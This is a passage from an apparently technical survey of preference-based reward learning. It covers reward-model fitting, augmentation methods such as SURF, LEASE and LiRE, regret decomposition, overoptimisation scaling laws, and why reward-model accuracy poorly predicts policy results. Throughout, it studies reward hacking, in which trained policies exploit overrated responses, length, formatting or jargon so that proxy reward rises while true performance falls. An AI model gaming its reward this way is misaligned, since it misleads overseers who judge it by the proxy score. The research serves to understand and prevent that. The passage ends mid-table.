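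Each segment lasted three moves. The first round of collection produced 1,437 usable answers. In every pair, the two segments had the same number of non-terminal steps (moves that did not end the episode), so either both vans were still driving after three moves or both had finished on the third. The researchers fitted a reward model to these answers with the usual summed-reward formula and computed the optimal policy for that model. This policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1.

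The pairs had not compared a longer drive with a shorter one. Suppose a reward model scores every step 2 too high, so that an ordinary move earns 1 instead of losing 1, and arriving earns 52 instead of 50. Both segments in a pair gain 6, so the labels can't reveal the error. A constant error like this was harmless in the 50-step drawer task, but here the van can end the episode, and the error makes driving on score higher than arriving. Knox and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so driving around forever at 1 per move is worth about 1,000, far more than arriving. Under the true reward, the same endless drive loses about 1,000. The constant a model ends up with depends on details of the fitting, such as its starting parameters.

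The second round added two kinds of pair. The first kind paired a drive that had ended with one that had not. For the second kind, the researchers took a drive that ended on its third move and made two versions of it. One version dropped the first move and added an empty step after the end, and the other started two moves later than the original. They paired each version with the original. The empty steps had a fixed reward of zero.

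Take a van that makes two ordinary moves and then arrives, and its copy that makes one move, arrives and does nothing:

| Segment | True return | Return with 2 added to every real step |
|---|---|---|
| Move, move, arrive | 48 | 54 |
| Move, arrive, nothing | 49 | 53 |

The early arrival now scores higher under the true reward and the late arrival scores higher under the faulty one, so a person's answer can distinguish the two rewards. The comparison works only because the empty step stays at zero in both columns, which assumes that the person also values it at zero. Knox and colleagues doubt that this assumption always holds. Someone who thinks of the van as free to take another job after arriving may give the time afterwards a positive value.

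The second round supplied the remaining 375 answers. (The paper's appendix gives 311, which doesn't match the paper's total.) To check which kind of pair had mattered, the researchers removed only the pairs in which a drive ended early, and the score fell back to −12.7. With both kinds included, even a random tenth of the full dataset, about 181 labels, gave a near-optimal policy every time they tried it. A small mixed set therefore did far better than 1,437 labels that didn't cover every kind of pair.

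Knox and colleagues also got a score of 0.999 from the first-round answers alone by changing the preference formula. Their alternative assumes that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible driving:

$$\text{shortfall}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[R(\text{segment})+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

where V* is the best return obtainable from a state. (They call this the segment's regret, which is not the regret of a trained policy.) If moves earned a positive reward, heading for the destination would be a mistake, and the predictions would change. Matched pairs can therefore expose a wrong constant under this formula. The drawback is that every candidate reward has its own V*, so fitting the reward means repeatedly estimating the best behaviour. On this small grid, the researchers approximated V* from a stock of about 70 policies computed in advance, which would be harder on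 a real robot.

Other researchers avoid the problem by making every episode the same length, or choose the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for example, shifted their predicted rewards to an average of zero. In a task that can end early, the choice of constant affects which policy is best, even though the labels provide no evidence for it.

### Cropped segments and pseudo-labels

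Some methods try to collect more varied behaviour before asking anyone for labels. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues first let the robot explore without a task. Its temporary reward is the logarithm of the distance from the current state to one of its near neighbours among the states already visited, so unfamiliar states give a higher reward. The first clips people label then show more than random movement. This approach depends on varied movement including some of the behaviour that matters for the task, which is less likely when a robot has many useless ways to move.

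SURF, an online method from 2022, creates extra training pairs from labeled ones by cropping each segment to a shorter run of steps and keeping the original label. If two segments have ten steps and the method crops both to eight, each has three possible starting points, so one label can yield nine training pairs. This assumes that the person would have given the same label after seeing only the crops.

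That fails when a single moment decided the answer. Suppose that in one segment a gripper hovers for nine steps, earning 0.1 at each, and then grasps the handle for 0.8, a total of 1.7. In the other segment, it moves steadily closer and earns 0.15 at each of ten steps, a total of 1.5. The person prefers the first segment, but only one of its three crops includes the grasp. The other two total 0.8 each, against 1.2 for each crop of the second segment. Six of the nine new pairs are therefore labeled wrongly, and they train the reward model to score hovering above moving closer. Cropping also can't add steps that were missing from the original segments. Cropping both segments to equal length would not have helped with the delivery van either.

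SURF's other technique is pseudo-labelling. The reward model predicts the answer for a pair that nobody has compared, and if the predicted probability is above a threshold, the method stores the prediction as though a person had given it. If the model gives segment A a 95% chance of being preferred and the method stores A as the answer, the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. Further training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two segments' scores.

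Pseudo-labelling relies on the reward model's confident predictions being correct. A model that has learned only to score closeness to the handle may assign a 95% probability that a gripper resting beside a closed drawer is better than one that has opened the drawer and moved away. Pseudo-labelling then adds this error to the training data and reinforces it. A person would have corrected the error, but the method saves labels by not asking people about pairs on which the model is confident.

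### Pairs from a learned dynamics model

SURF gets its unlabelled pairs by running the agent in the environment. LEASE works offline, so it has to generate them:

1. It trains several dynamics models on the recordings. Each predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. It fits three reward models to the 100 labelled pairs.
3. It runs the current policy inside the dynamics models, usually for ten steps at a time, and pairs up the resulting segments.
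4. The reward models predict an answer for each pair. A filter keeps the pair only if their average prediction is confident enough and they roughly agree.
5. The reward models train once more, on the real labels and the pairs that passed.

In a typical setting, LEASE keeps a pair only if the three models' predicted probabilities for the preferred segment average more than 0.85 and have a standard deviation below 0.05. Predictions of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89 pass, with an average of 0.91 and a standard deviation of about 0.02. Predictions of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 average 0.88, which would pass a filter based on confidence alone, but LEASE discards the pair because their standard deviation is about 0.13.

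The check for agreement helped a little on three robot-hand datasets. The pseudo-labels were 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than with a confidence-only filter like SURF's, and the policies scored 2 to 8 points higher. Even then, the reward models were wrong on 11% to 15% of the preference data. According to Liu and colleagues' error bound, generating more pairs reduces the error from a small sample but not the error from wrong pseudo-labels, which grows with the share that are wrong.

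Without any filter, the predicted rewards shrank to a narrow range and became less accurate than those learned from the 100 labels alone. On one walking dataset, the policy scored 77.7 without generated pairs, 77.4 with unfiltered ones and 98.6 with filtered ones, though the last score varied by about 18 points between runs.

The dynamics model may also fail, because its segments may show movements that the real robot could never make. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a less accurate model by training it for fewer steps. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, raising the model's prediction error from 1.05 to 2.36 lowered the policy's score from 132.5 to 87.7, and scores varied very widely between runs.

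Agreement between reward models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three learn from the same 100 answers. In the delivery task, three models could end up with three different constants. They would then agree on matched pairs and disagree on pairs of unequal length, so the filter would discard the unequal pairs, the only ones that could correct the constant. If the models shared the same wrong constant, the filter would accept wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds for each task, which would be harder for someone without access to the true reward.

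### Ranked lists in place of isolated pairs

LiRE, a method from 2024, gets extra pairs from a ranked list of segments. A person compares a new segment with the middle one in the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on until its place is clear. If the person judges two segments equally good, they share a rank. Six answers are enough to place a new segment in a list of 63, which gives its order relative to all of them. Building a list of 100 segments takes at most 573 comparisons and produces 4,950 ordered pairs, between eight and nine per comparison.

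LiRE fills in the missing labels by assuming transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. How many pairs a wrong answer reverses depends on how close in quality the two segments were. A mistake between near neighbours usually reverses only one or two. But if a new segment is better than 59 of the 63 on the list and the person carelessly ranks it below the middle one, 28 of the derived pairs are reversed even if the next five answers are right. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about 5% of answers will be wrong even for obvious pairs, and roughly a quarter of these six-answer placements will contain at least one such mistake. Combining answers from people who want different things causes similar errors, because there may be no single order that fits them all.

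A correct ranking can also leave out how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. The ranking is win, safe, lose whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. They tested the summed-reward formula on small tasks with gambles like this, using 3,000 pairs and an error-free labeller. In two of the four settings, it failed to produce a near-optimal policy in any of the ten tasks. When they added the random errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the problem went away in one of those two settings, because how often people reverse an answer carries some information about the size of the gap.

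LiRE also needs the same segments to appear in several comparisons. An existing dataset of separate pairs may have few repeated segments, so few extra preferences can be inferred by transitivity. When Yang and colleagues tried LiRE on human-labelled recordings of the pen task, it scored 4.5, while their own method scored 70.2. They attribute the low score to LiRE's reliance on repeated segments. On a button-pressing dataset from LiRE's developers, the two methods were almost level, with success rates of 70.0% and 71.2%.

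## How policy training turns reward errors into lost performance

The reward model will still contain errors no matter how efficiently a method uses its labels. How much these errors reduce performance depends on which of them the trained policy encounters.

Write r̂ for the learned reward and Ĵ(π) for the return it predicts for a policy π. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the policy that training produces. Adding and subtracting the two predicted returns splits the regret into three parts:

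$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{underrating of the best policy}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{shortfall in training}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overrating of the trained policy}}$$

The shortfall in training is positive only if the algorithm fails to find a policy that scores as well as π* on the reward model. A perfect optimiser makes the shortfall zero or negative, so any remaining regret comes from errors in the reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for language models in which performance includes the KL penalty. In that version, exact optimisation gives a shortfall of −β KL(π*‖π̂), which is never positive.

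(A constant added to every reward cancels in the sum, so the size of each reward-error part means something only once the zero point of the reward is fixed.)

Overrating the trained policy π̂ is usually more dangerous than underrating the best policy. Training selects π̂ for its high predicted return, which favours behaviour that the reward model happens to overrate. The best policy doesn't depend on the labels, so chance errors in rating its behaviour are about as likely to be too low as too high, and good coverage keeps them small.

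Suppose 100 responses are all worth 0.5, and the reward model's predictions have random, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. A response picked in advance has an expected error of zero, but the response with the highest prediction is overrated by about 0.5 on average, because the largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Xiong and colleagues explain that the part of the regret that comes from this overrating is hard to bound because the reward error and the policy both depend on the same dataset.

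### One overrated response in a hundred

The selection did no harm in that case because all the responses were equally good. Now suppose that 80 of the 100 responses are worth 0.5, 19 are worth 1 and one is worth 0. The untrained policy produces each response with equal probability. The reward model scores 99 responses exactly right but gives the worthless one a score of 2. Its mean squared error is 2²/100 = 0.04, and it misranks only the 99 pairs that include the worthless response, which are 2% of all pairs.

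For a policy that can take any probabilities, the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution:

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(predicted reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A lower β means stronger optimisation.

| Penalty β | Chance of the worthless response | Predicted reward | True reward | True reward with a correct model |
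|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 1.58 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

Light training helps, because the 19 good responses gain probability too. True reward peaks at about 0.62 near β = 0.75, then falls with further training to half its starting value. Training past that peak is called overoptimisation. The predicted reward rises throughout, so someone watching only that number would think training was going well.

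The damage grows so fast because a response's weight depends exponentially on the reward error divided by β. Overrating a response by 2 multiplies its weight by about 7 (e²) when β is 1, but by about 3,000 (e⁸) when β is 0.25.

The regret decomposition traces the loss to the reward model's overrating of the trained policy. Here π* is a policy that always gives one of the good responses, for a true reward of 1. At β = 0.25 the trained policy earns a true reward of 0.29, so its regret is 0.71. This regret is the sum of three terms. The first is the model's underrating of π*, which is 0 because the model also gives π* a reward of 1. The second is the shortfall in training, which is 1 − 1.58 = −0.58 because the model gives the trained policy a reward of 1.58. The third is the overrating of the trained policy, which is 1.58 − 0.29 = 1.29.

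An error in the other direction would have barely reduced performance. Suppose the odd response is really worth 1, like the 19 good ones, and the model predicts −1. The mean squared error is again 0.04. At β = 0.25 the policy avoids that response, uses the other good ones and earns 0.82, within 0.01 of what it would earn with a correct model. Underrating a good response greatly reduces performance only when there is no good substitute. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey that performance depends on the error at the response the policy ends up choosing, which can be large even when the model is accurate on average.

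How the policy uses the scores matters as well. Best-of-n sampling does no training: it draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In the example its expected true reward is

$$0.99^{\,n}-0.5\times 0.8^{\,n},$$

which climbs to 0.85 at n = 11 and drops to 0.37 by n = 100. The peak is much higher than 0.62 because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference how far the worthless response is overrated. But a large enough n will find that response almost every time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a theoretical paper from 2025, gives conditions under which true reward changes direction only once as this kind of selection gets stronger.

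### Errors that more labels can and cannot remove

A reward model may overrate a response because few comparisons include it. With 100 random comparisons among the 100 responses, each response appears in two on average. Suppose the worthless one is compared with two responses worth 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it wins each comparison with probability 0.38 and both with probability 0.14. If it wins both, the labels contain no evidence against it, and maximum likelihood keeps raising its score until some other limit on the model stops it. A dataset with many rare, poor responses will contain a few that won all their comparisons by chance, and policy training will favour them.

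More labels fix this kind of error, as long as they cover that response. If the worthless response is compared 50 times with responses worth 0.5, it has only about a 3% chance of winning more than half the comparisons.

More labels can't fix a reward model that is too simple to express the true reward. Suppose answers can be short, medium or long, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 respectively, and the reward model can only multiply length by a single weight. If the policy that produced the data writes short and medium answers 45% of the time each and long ones 10% of the time, most comparisons between different lengths are between short and medium, and the longer answer usually wins. Even with unlimited labels, the best-fitting weight is about +0.35 per step in length. The reward model therefore scores long answers highest, and a policy trained hard on it writes long answers, whose true reward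 is 0.

If the data policy instead writes medium and long answers 45% of the time each and short ones 10%, the best weight is −0.35 and training leads to short answers, which are also worth nothing. Both datasets contain all three lengths and come from the same judges, but one fitted reward favors longer answers and the other favors shorter ones.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the same dependence appears when every response has its own freely adjustable score, if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Let μ be the policy that produced the data, P(y ≻ z) the actual chance that a random person prefers y to z, and σ the logistic function. With unlimited labels, the loss is at its minimum when, for every response y,

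$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(z)\big)=\sum_z \mu(z)\,P(y\succ z).$$

The left side is the predicted rate at which y beats the data policy's responses, and the right side is the actual rate. The fit only has to match this average, so it can be wrong about particular pairs if the errors cancel out. A different data policy weights the pairs differently, so the errors no longer cancel out. Munos and colleagues prove that if the best fit gets even one pair wrong, there is another data policy that produces the same set of responses in different proportions and leads to different rewards.

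One of their examples has three responses, A, B and C, and a population split into three types. One type always prefers B to A, another A to C, and the third C to B. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types are equally common, a randomly chosen person prefers B to A with probability 2/3, and the same is true for A over C and C over B.

If the data policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the fitted scores are 0.48 for B, 0 for A and −0.48 for C. Training on these scores moves the policy towards B, although people prefer C to B by two to one. A reward model fitted to the new policy's responses, which are now mostly B, ranks C highest, and one fitted to a policy that mostly gives C ranks A highest. Repeated refitting and retraining can therefore move the policy from B to C to A and back to B. No single score per response could describe this population's preferences,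 so there is no true reward for the model to learn.

In practice, the two kinds of error occur together and are hard to tell apart. One rough test is to collect more comparisons from the same data policy. This should shrink errors caused by too few labels, but not those caused by a model that can't fit the truth.

### How errors build up over steps

When a policy acts over many steps, the same reward error can count many times toward its predicted return, rather than once as it would for a single response. Suppose the reward model scores each step spent resting the gripper on the drawer handle 0.1 too high and is right about every other step. Over forty such steps, the error adds 4 to the predicted return (without discounting), which may be more than the predicted gain from opening the drawer.

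The critic's targets include the discounted value of the next state, so reward errors also distort its value estimates for earlier states, even those that the reward model scores correctly. If the reward model overrates one step by 1 and the policy reliably reaches that step, then with γ = 0.9 the estimated value rises by 0.9 one step earlier and by about 0.35 ten steps earlier. The policy can therefore learn to head towards an overrated step from many steps away.

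In offline training, reward errors can lead the policy to choose a route that nobody recorded. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six states. The recordings contain four routes: 1–3–5, 1–4–6, 2–4–5 and 2–4–6. From state 1, the best route is 1–3–5. The step from 4 to 5 is worth 2, but the reward model scores it 3. A critic that works step by step can join the start of 1–4–6 to the end of 2–4–5, and this error makes the combined route 1–4–5 look better than 1–3–5.

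The labels comparing full routes don't correct the error, because the route containing the step from 4 to 5 wins both of its comparisons, so raising that step's score lowers the cross-entropy loss. Offline algorithms usually guard against unfamiliar actions by lowering their estimated values, but here every step of the bad route is in the recordings and only the combination is new.

Joining parts of different recordings is also how offline algorithms improve on the behaviour they learn from, so forbidding it would limit that improvement. Tu and colleagues start by imitating recorded trajectories with high predicted returns and gradually give the critic more influence.

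### The curves measured in 2022

Human labels are too expensive to use for measuring true reward at many points during training, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

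The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b as fitted constants, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and, if the formula holds that far, returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

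Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance on the test pairs. Above that number, more data helped, but it had to be new. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score over one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

In a comparison of only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any sooner. Both policies reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, though the larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less.

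The KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

They also used the shape of the curves to work out what kind of error was responsible. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the gold reward is normally distributed too. Then a fixed fraction of any predicted gain is real:

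$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, half of the predicted improvement doesn't occur, but the gold score keeps rising, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, for which the proxy score no longer tracks the gold score. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the policy may keep lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit.

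Methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also have this problem. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

### How far more comparisons move the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias found one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt.

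The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so these results don't settle the exact form, but they do show that returns diminish very quickly. The pattern persisted when the researchers added Bradley-Terry noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

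Their theory explains why growth might be this slow. It treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so a label reveals nothing about responses outside its own pair. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and the most a policy can do is pick the best of those that suit the prompt. If a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt, and the policy may move at most K from the reference in KL divergence, its average gain over the reference policy is at most

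$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With s = 1 and p = 0.01, the ceiling set by the labels is 3.3 for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 for a million, so a hundred times as many labels raises it by about 37%. The formula also suggests a limit on how far to train. With 10,000 comparisons, a KL divergence beyond about 5.3 can't raise the ceiling any further. The limit is about 9.9 with a million comparisons, and it rises by only about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in labels.

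This is consistent with the earlier bounds, in which regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, because those bounds compare the trained policy with a fixed target that the data already cover. In Aouad and colleagues' model, there is always a better response that nobody has labelled, and more comparisons make more of these responses attainable. The model is pessimistic because real reward models generalise from one response to another, but the proxies in the experiment still followed the predicted trend.

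In theory, overoptimisation never happens if the reward model gives each response its expected true reward given all the labels, because the predicted and true rewards of any policy trained on it are then equal on average. Such a model would score a response that had won two out of two comparisons only a little above average. Most reward models are instead fitted by maximum likelihood, which doesn't adjust scores when there is little evidence. Methods that penalise uncertain rewards are meant to correct for this.

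Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so their rule still needs testing with human labels and actual policy training. Training can produce the same divergence. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a language model trained on legal questions, measured true performance by correct answers rather than human approval. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Over the full run, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions fell by 43 percentage points, and the answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

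## Why reward-model accuracy is a weak guide to the policy it will train

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers usually test a reward model first, on comparisons held out from its training data. The most common measure is accuracy, the share of these pairs in which the model gives the preferred behaviour the higher score. Another is log-likelihood, the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so higher is better. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how confident the model is in each prediction.

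Suppose the true gap between two segments is 1, so that people prefer the better one 73% of the time. A model with the right gap has an average log-likelihood of −0.58 per answer. A model that doubles every reward predicts 88% and has a log-likelihood of −0.66, little better than the −0.69 of a coin flip. Yet it ranks every pair as before, and the best policy under the doubled reward is the same. (With a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.)

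Policy training compares behaviours that the current policy produces and makes those that score above average more likely. The reward model therefore has to rank these behaviours correctly and separate their scores enough for training to make progress. Held-out pairs often come from other policies, and accuracy on them does not show whether the scores of the current policy's behaviours are far enough apart.

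In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra called this problem "objective mismatch" in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The term comes from work on agents that learn to predict their environment, where the most accurate predictions do not always lead to the best control. With language models, people tend to assume that a better reward model produces a better policy, and that a policy with a higher reward-model score will do better in the final evaluation. Lambert and Calandra argued that nobody had established either link. They also noted that reward models' accuracy on held-out data often peaks at 60% to 75%.

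### A perfectly accurate reward that trains slowly

Take a policy that can set the probability of each response separately. Each response has a logit, a number whose exponential determines its share of the probability. Without a KL penalty, training changes the logit of response y at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[\hat r(y)-\hat J(\pi)\big],$$

where Ĵ(π) is the policy's current average score. Suppose the policy gives two responses equally often and the better one scores 1 higher. Its probability climbs from 50% to 90% in a certain time. If it scores only 0.01 higher, the same climb takes 100 times as long, though the model ranks the pair correctly in both cases.

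If a reward model's scores are all too close together, multiplying them by 100 would spread them out. That wouldn't fix a model that gives clearly different scores to responses the policy rarely produces but nearly equal scores to the ones it usually produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this problem by reward variance, which is how much the scores vary when the policy answers the same prompt many times. They prove that low variance slows the growth of both the predicted and the true reward, however accurate the model is. When the variance falls a thousandfold, their lower bound on the training time rises tenfold. They also construct a reward model that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly but still raises the true reward quickly, because it scores one good response far above all the others.

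To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five others on its labels. The training pairs came either from the policy itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, or from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its scores in the same order but squeezed them closer together. All the rewards were on a common scale.

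| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, all prompts with the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

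The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate models. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one learned model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training on a learned model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be perfectly accurate with low variance, so it doesn't show that accuracy hurts. With more accurate models, the policy also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence.

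The last two columns show that, of the five learned models, the one that did best on the dataset's responses did worst on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never produces the first response learns almost nothing from the model that rewards it, but may learn quickly from the other. In tests with four public reward models, the one that produced the largest gain in true reward varied between language models. Training on the reward model with the widest spread of scores raised that model's own predicted reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce a matching gain in true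 reward.

Best-of-n sampling ignores the size of the scores, so small gaps between them don't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy also counts every misranked pair as equally bad. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (April 2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues used the logit equation to work out which errors matter. Their theory covers a single prompt and training with exact gradients.

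An error in the reward model's score for a response is usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's starting average. Training only raises that average, so the response stays below it and its own score keeps pushing its logit down. It makes little difference whether the reward model scores it −0.2 or −0.9. The error can matter if the response is really the best one available, or if the policy represents it much like a high-scoring response, since raising the probability of one then raises the probability of the other.

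Errors on very rare responses are harmless too, at least for a while, because a response's effect on training is proportional to its probability. The formal guarantee is extremely cautious. With a score error of 2 and ten training steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the response's initial probability must be below about 5 in ten million to guarantee that the policy stays within one percentage point of where the true reward would have taken it.

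The guarantee covers a limited time, so it doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which a worthless response given 1% of the time at first came to dominate the policy at a low β. The KL formula used there describes the policy at the end of training. A response that starts a hundred times rarer needs roughly a hundred times as long to dominate, but it still can if its score is high enough.

Reward-model errors can also help, because training on the true reward can stall. In one of Shang and colleagues' small tests, the best response has a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 50%, and three bad ones, with rewards of −1 each, share the rest. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre response's logit grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the best one's grows at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The best response loses probability at first. Training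 on the true reward moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre response and then almost stops, because the policy rarely produces anything better to compare it with.

If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the average score drops to −0.9. The mediocre response's logit then shrinks at a rate of 0.05, while the best one's grows at 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1, so the policy moves directly to the best response.

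Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best response's starting probability, p, shrinks, but their bounds guarantee only slow growth. Training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the mediocre score and at most on the order of 1/p without it. For p of one in a million, the ratio of these bounds is about 3, ignoring constants. But if the policy represents the two responses as similar, marking down the mediocre one can also hold back the best one, and training may then never reach it.

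The familiar harmful error is for the reward model to score a bad response above the best one. A bad response with a middling score can also harm training, if it starts out more probable than the best response and scores above the policy's average. The policy then stalls on it, as it would on a mediocre response. Accuracy on a test pair of these two responses would not reveal the problem, because the reward model still ranks the best one higher.

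A test of the stalling effect used rewards that a program computes from rules. A small language model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both could lead it to learn both, but in the main example it did so in about half the runs and learned neither in the rest.

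### Thirteen reward models and four policies

The same study measured how well accuracy predicts results. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 public reward models, with three runs per combination, and used ArmoRM as the true reward. They measured each reward model's accuracy on 500 of the training prompts and on RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, with ArmoRM supplying the correct answers for both. Their published results give these rank correlations between accuracy and the gain in true reward:

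| Language model | Correlation, training prompts | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Share of the best gain lost by choosing the most accurate model on training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | −0.2 | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | −0.4 | 18% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.9 | 16% |

On the training prompts, the correlations are weak partly because the 13 accuracies ran only from 78% to 86%, and each has a sampling error of nearly 2 points on 500 prompts. Among reward models this close in accuracy, other properties can easily matter more. A narrow range doesn't explain the findings on RewardBench 2, where accuracy ran from 39% to 74%. For OLMo, the ranking by RewardBench 2 accuracy was nearly the reverse of the ranking by results.

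No single score for a reward model could have predicted its effect on every policy, because the same reward model can improve one policy and harm another. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had an accuracy of 82.8% on the training prompts, in the middle of the 13 reward models. It raised OLMo's true reward by 0.281, the largest gain any of them gave OLMo, but lowered the smaller Llama model's by 1.945 and Qwen's by 0.969. The other 12 reward models improved both the smaller Llama model and Qwen.

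### Offline tasks that hardly need a reward

In simulated control, a reward model's log-likelihood has been no better than its accuracy at predicting policy quality. In September 2026, Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, which is used to choose informative comparisons. The resulting reward models differed markedly in held-out log-likelihood, but the policies an offline algorithm trained on them were of similar quality on average across 12 D4RL tasks.

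Scale may explain part of this. Zhou and Biyik normalised the rewards before training the policies, which removes errors like the doubling in the example above. But the tasks themselves may also be at fault. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in D4RL datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average, and trained policies as usual:

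| Recordings | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
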